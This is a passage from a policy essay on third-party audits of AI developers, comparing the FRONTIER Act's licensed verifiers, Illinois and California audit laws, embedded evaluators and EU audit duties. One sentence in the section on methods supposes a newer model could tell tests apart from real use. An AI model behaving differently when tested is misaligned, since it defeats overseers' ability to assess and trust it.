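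At the third level, a licensed verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them. In the example of the two laboratory models, the verifier could object to both.

To do this, the verifier needs a standard for what is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 50,000 people, an average of five deaths a year. If the model also helps doctors save 100 lives a year, it passes. But nobody can measure a probability like that with much confidence, and some people would refuse to accept any avoidable chance of 50,000 deaths in exchange for saving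 100 lives a year.

The definition also adds up benefits and risks regardless of who gets which. Porter and colleagues designed their template for ethics cases to prevent that. So although the bill is about safety, it would leave a private organisation to make an ethical judgement about how much danger the public should accept and for what benefits.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model or restrict its use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the final order could be renewed. No other audit in this area can lead so directly to a product being stopped. Penalties for breaking the audit and verification rules would reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million in total for a first violation in Illinois.

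The bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The verifier could keep its licence only if it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry the remedy out. The Oxford group had suggested a similar penalty. The rule would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems. It could also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, in case they later have to defend their licence.

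The bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) says the uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. If Congress kept the clause but weakened the audit requirement in later negotiations, the public could end up with weaker protection than Illinois has already enacted.

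In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill, including the proposed third-party assessments. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind. The bill would regulate OpenAI, so the company's support is some evidence that it considers audits workable. It is weaker evidence that the audits would be demanding, because a developer also gains from following one set of rules instead of several.

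### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have both evaluated models from OpenAI. Evaluators can also be embedded, working inside the company with access much like an employee's.

An embedded evaluator avoids some of the problems that AstraZeneca's auditors had. Someone who works inside a company for months can notice a project that nobody mentioned in an interview, and doesn't have to rely on managers to choose what to review. The role is also fairly close to Wu's idea of an observer in the lab, though the evaluator's job is to assess risk rather than write a history of decisions.

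An embedded evaluator is in a weaker position than a government bank examiner, because a developer that invited the evaluator voluntarily can withdraw the invitation. A bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave.

The value of the access also depends on what the evaluator may publish. Suppose an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons, and the developer removes the details from the report because criminals could use them. That is a good reason, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment of how serious the flaw is. Even narrow redactions can remove the most important part of a report. If the developer can also delay publication, people may be using the model before they learn about the flaw.

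### Two European duties

For comparison, one European Union law requires a detailed file but usually no outside audit, and another requires an outside audit every year.

Under the AI Act of 2024, the provider of a "high-risk" system must write a technical file before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date, and store it for ten years. Systems that decide whether people are creditworthy are high-risk, so the bank's loan model would need a file. The file must describe the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. Maria Lindqvist's signed entry about fairness and defaults contains much of what the file should include.

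For most high-risk systems, including those for credit and hiring, the provider then assesses its own compliance. No outsider has to look at the file unless a regulator asks for it. The law thus requires something close to an audit trail but relies on the provider to check it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

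The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the platforms comply with the Act, so the platforms cannot choose their own principles. The Act includes a duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, elections and children, which makes these audits closer to ethics than the Illinois ones. A firm cannot audit a platform if it sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the report, with redactions, and explain how it will respond to the recommendations.

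The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors found that several large platforms had failed to meet particular duties, so auditors do sometimes report against the platforms that choose and pay them. But some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were among the ones readers most needed to know about.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, sees the Illinois law as part of the same trend as the European platform audits, in which companies must show that their processes work as well as document them. But a European auditor can fault a platform for falling short of the law's standard on risk, while an Illinois auditor mostly judges a developer against the developer's own standard.

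### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

Opponents of California's register argued that it came too early. Citizen Portal, which covers legislative hearings, reports the testimony on an earlier draft of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said that AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors. Its representative warned that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, pointed to financial audits and said businesses would not work without them.

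The Chamber had a point about the state of the field. Many of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed in 2022 doubted that their work was "true" auditing. The final law asks auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few companies build models large enough for the Illinois law to cover, so an auditor that specialises in these companies will have only a handful of possible clients and a financial reason to avoid falling out with any of them.

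But if lawmakers wait for a profession to form before requiring audits, they could wait a long time, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. The auditors in Schiff and colleagues' study expected new laws to be the main source of demand. The timing of the new laws is awkward, though. Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028, the deadline for California's criteria and a year before its register opens, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to decide for themselves what a good audit contains.

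### Whether the methods can keep up

An annual audit suits a company whose products change slowly. If a developer releases a new model every two months, an auditor who visits each January will examine six releases, and the earliest may be nearly a year old and out of use.

Process audits go out of date more slowly than tests. A rule that no model may be released until a named executive has read the test results can apply to all six releases, and an auditor can check compliance each time. But the executive might be reading results from a test that the newest model can easily pass or can distinguish from real use. The procedure would then provide no protection, even though the developer had followed it correctly. Boeing's engineers also had a procedure for assessing hazards, and it failed because they did not apply it properly to a more powerful version of the software.

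Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants for a verifier's licence would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with changes in technology, and the government would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. Verifiers would also be able to see a very large developer's records at any time, not just during the annual audit. These are sensible rules, but a regulator can enforce them only if it employs people who can recognise an obsolete method. New York City's department missed most of the problems in hiring audits, even though the calculations in those audits involved little more than division.

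### Records made at the time

The Illinois Act requires developers to publish documents and keep unredacted copies, but not to record each decision when they make it. The auditor has a right to the necessary materials, but this does not help if no one recorded the decision.

Suppose a developer's managers decide in February to release a model despite a worrying test, because a competitor is about to launch. In November, before the auditor arrives, the team writes that it "reviewed the results and judged the safeguards adequate". That may be true, and it would satisfy a framework in which the developer promises a review, but it would leave out the competitor, just as the bank's April entry about foreign credit records left out the staff shortage. Germer's complaint about the lack of such records applies to this law as much as to the proposals in Congress.

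Developers may resist a stricter rule because detailed records take time and lawyers for an injured person could use them in court. It might be enough to record a few facts, such as the test results available on the day of release, who approved the release, who objected, and which version of the framework was in force. Europe's technical file comes closer to this because the provider must complete it before selling the system, though a team could still write most of it in the last week.

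A developer can also bind itself through its own framework. If it promises there to keep a dated record of every release decision, the Illinois auditor has to check for those records, and the developer must disclose any missing record as a deviation. The Act gives developers little incentive to make such a promise.

### Audits as a defence in court

Critics of auditing worry that companies will use a good audit to escape responsibility. For example, if a criminal used an AI model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer might use its audit to avoid liability when the family sued. The history of California's SB 813 shows that this could have happened.

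An early version of the bill made certification an "affirmative defense". A developer whose model was certified by an approved private body at the time of the injury could have used the certificate to defeat the claim. The next version created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The family could then have won only by producing enough evidence to overturn the presumption. Later versions dropped both provisions. In the law that passed, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so the court can weigh it along with the other evidence.

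One argument for the protection that legislators removed is that verification in California is voluntary, and a company that gains nothing from it may not bother. An unfavourable audit might also help the family's lawyers, so a developer with doubts about its model has a reason not to commission one. New York employers with low impact ratios have the same reason to keep their audits private.

But a legal shield would have been risky because the state had not yet written criteria for a good audit, and developers could choose and pay their own certifiers. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed by a mistake would have borne the losses. The final wording seems the better choice for now. A limited presumption would be easier to defend if the state later assigned auditors and published their findings.

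Illinois avoids the question more simply by making audits compulsory. Its Act states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that passes its audit can still be sued under those laws. A favourable audit report could help a developer accused of overstating its safety. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and the developer would probably show the court the report to argue that its statements were exempt.
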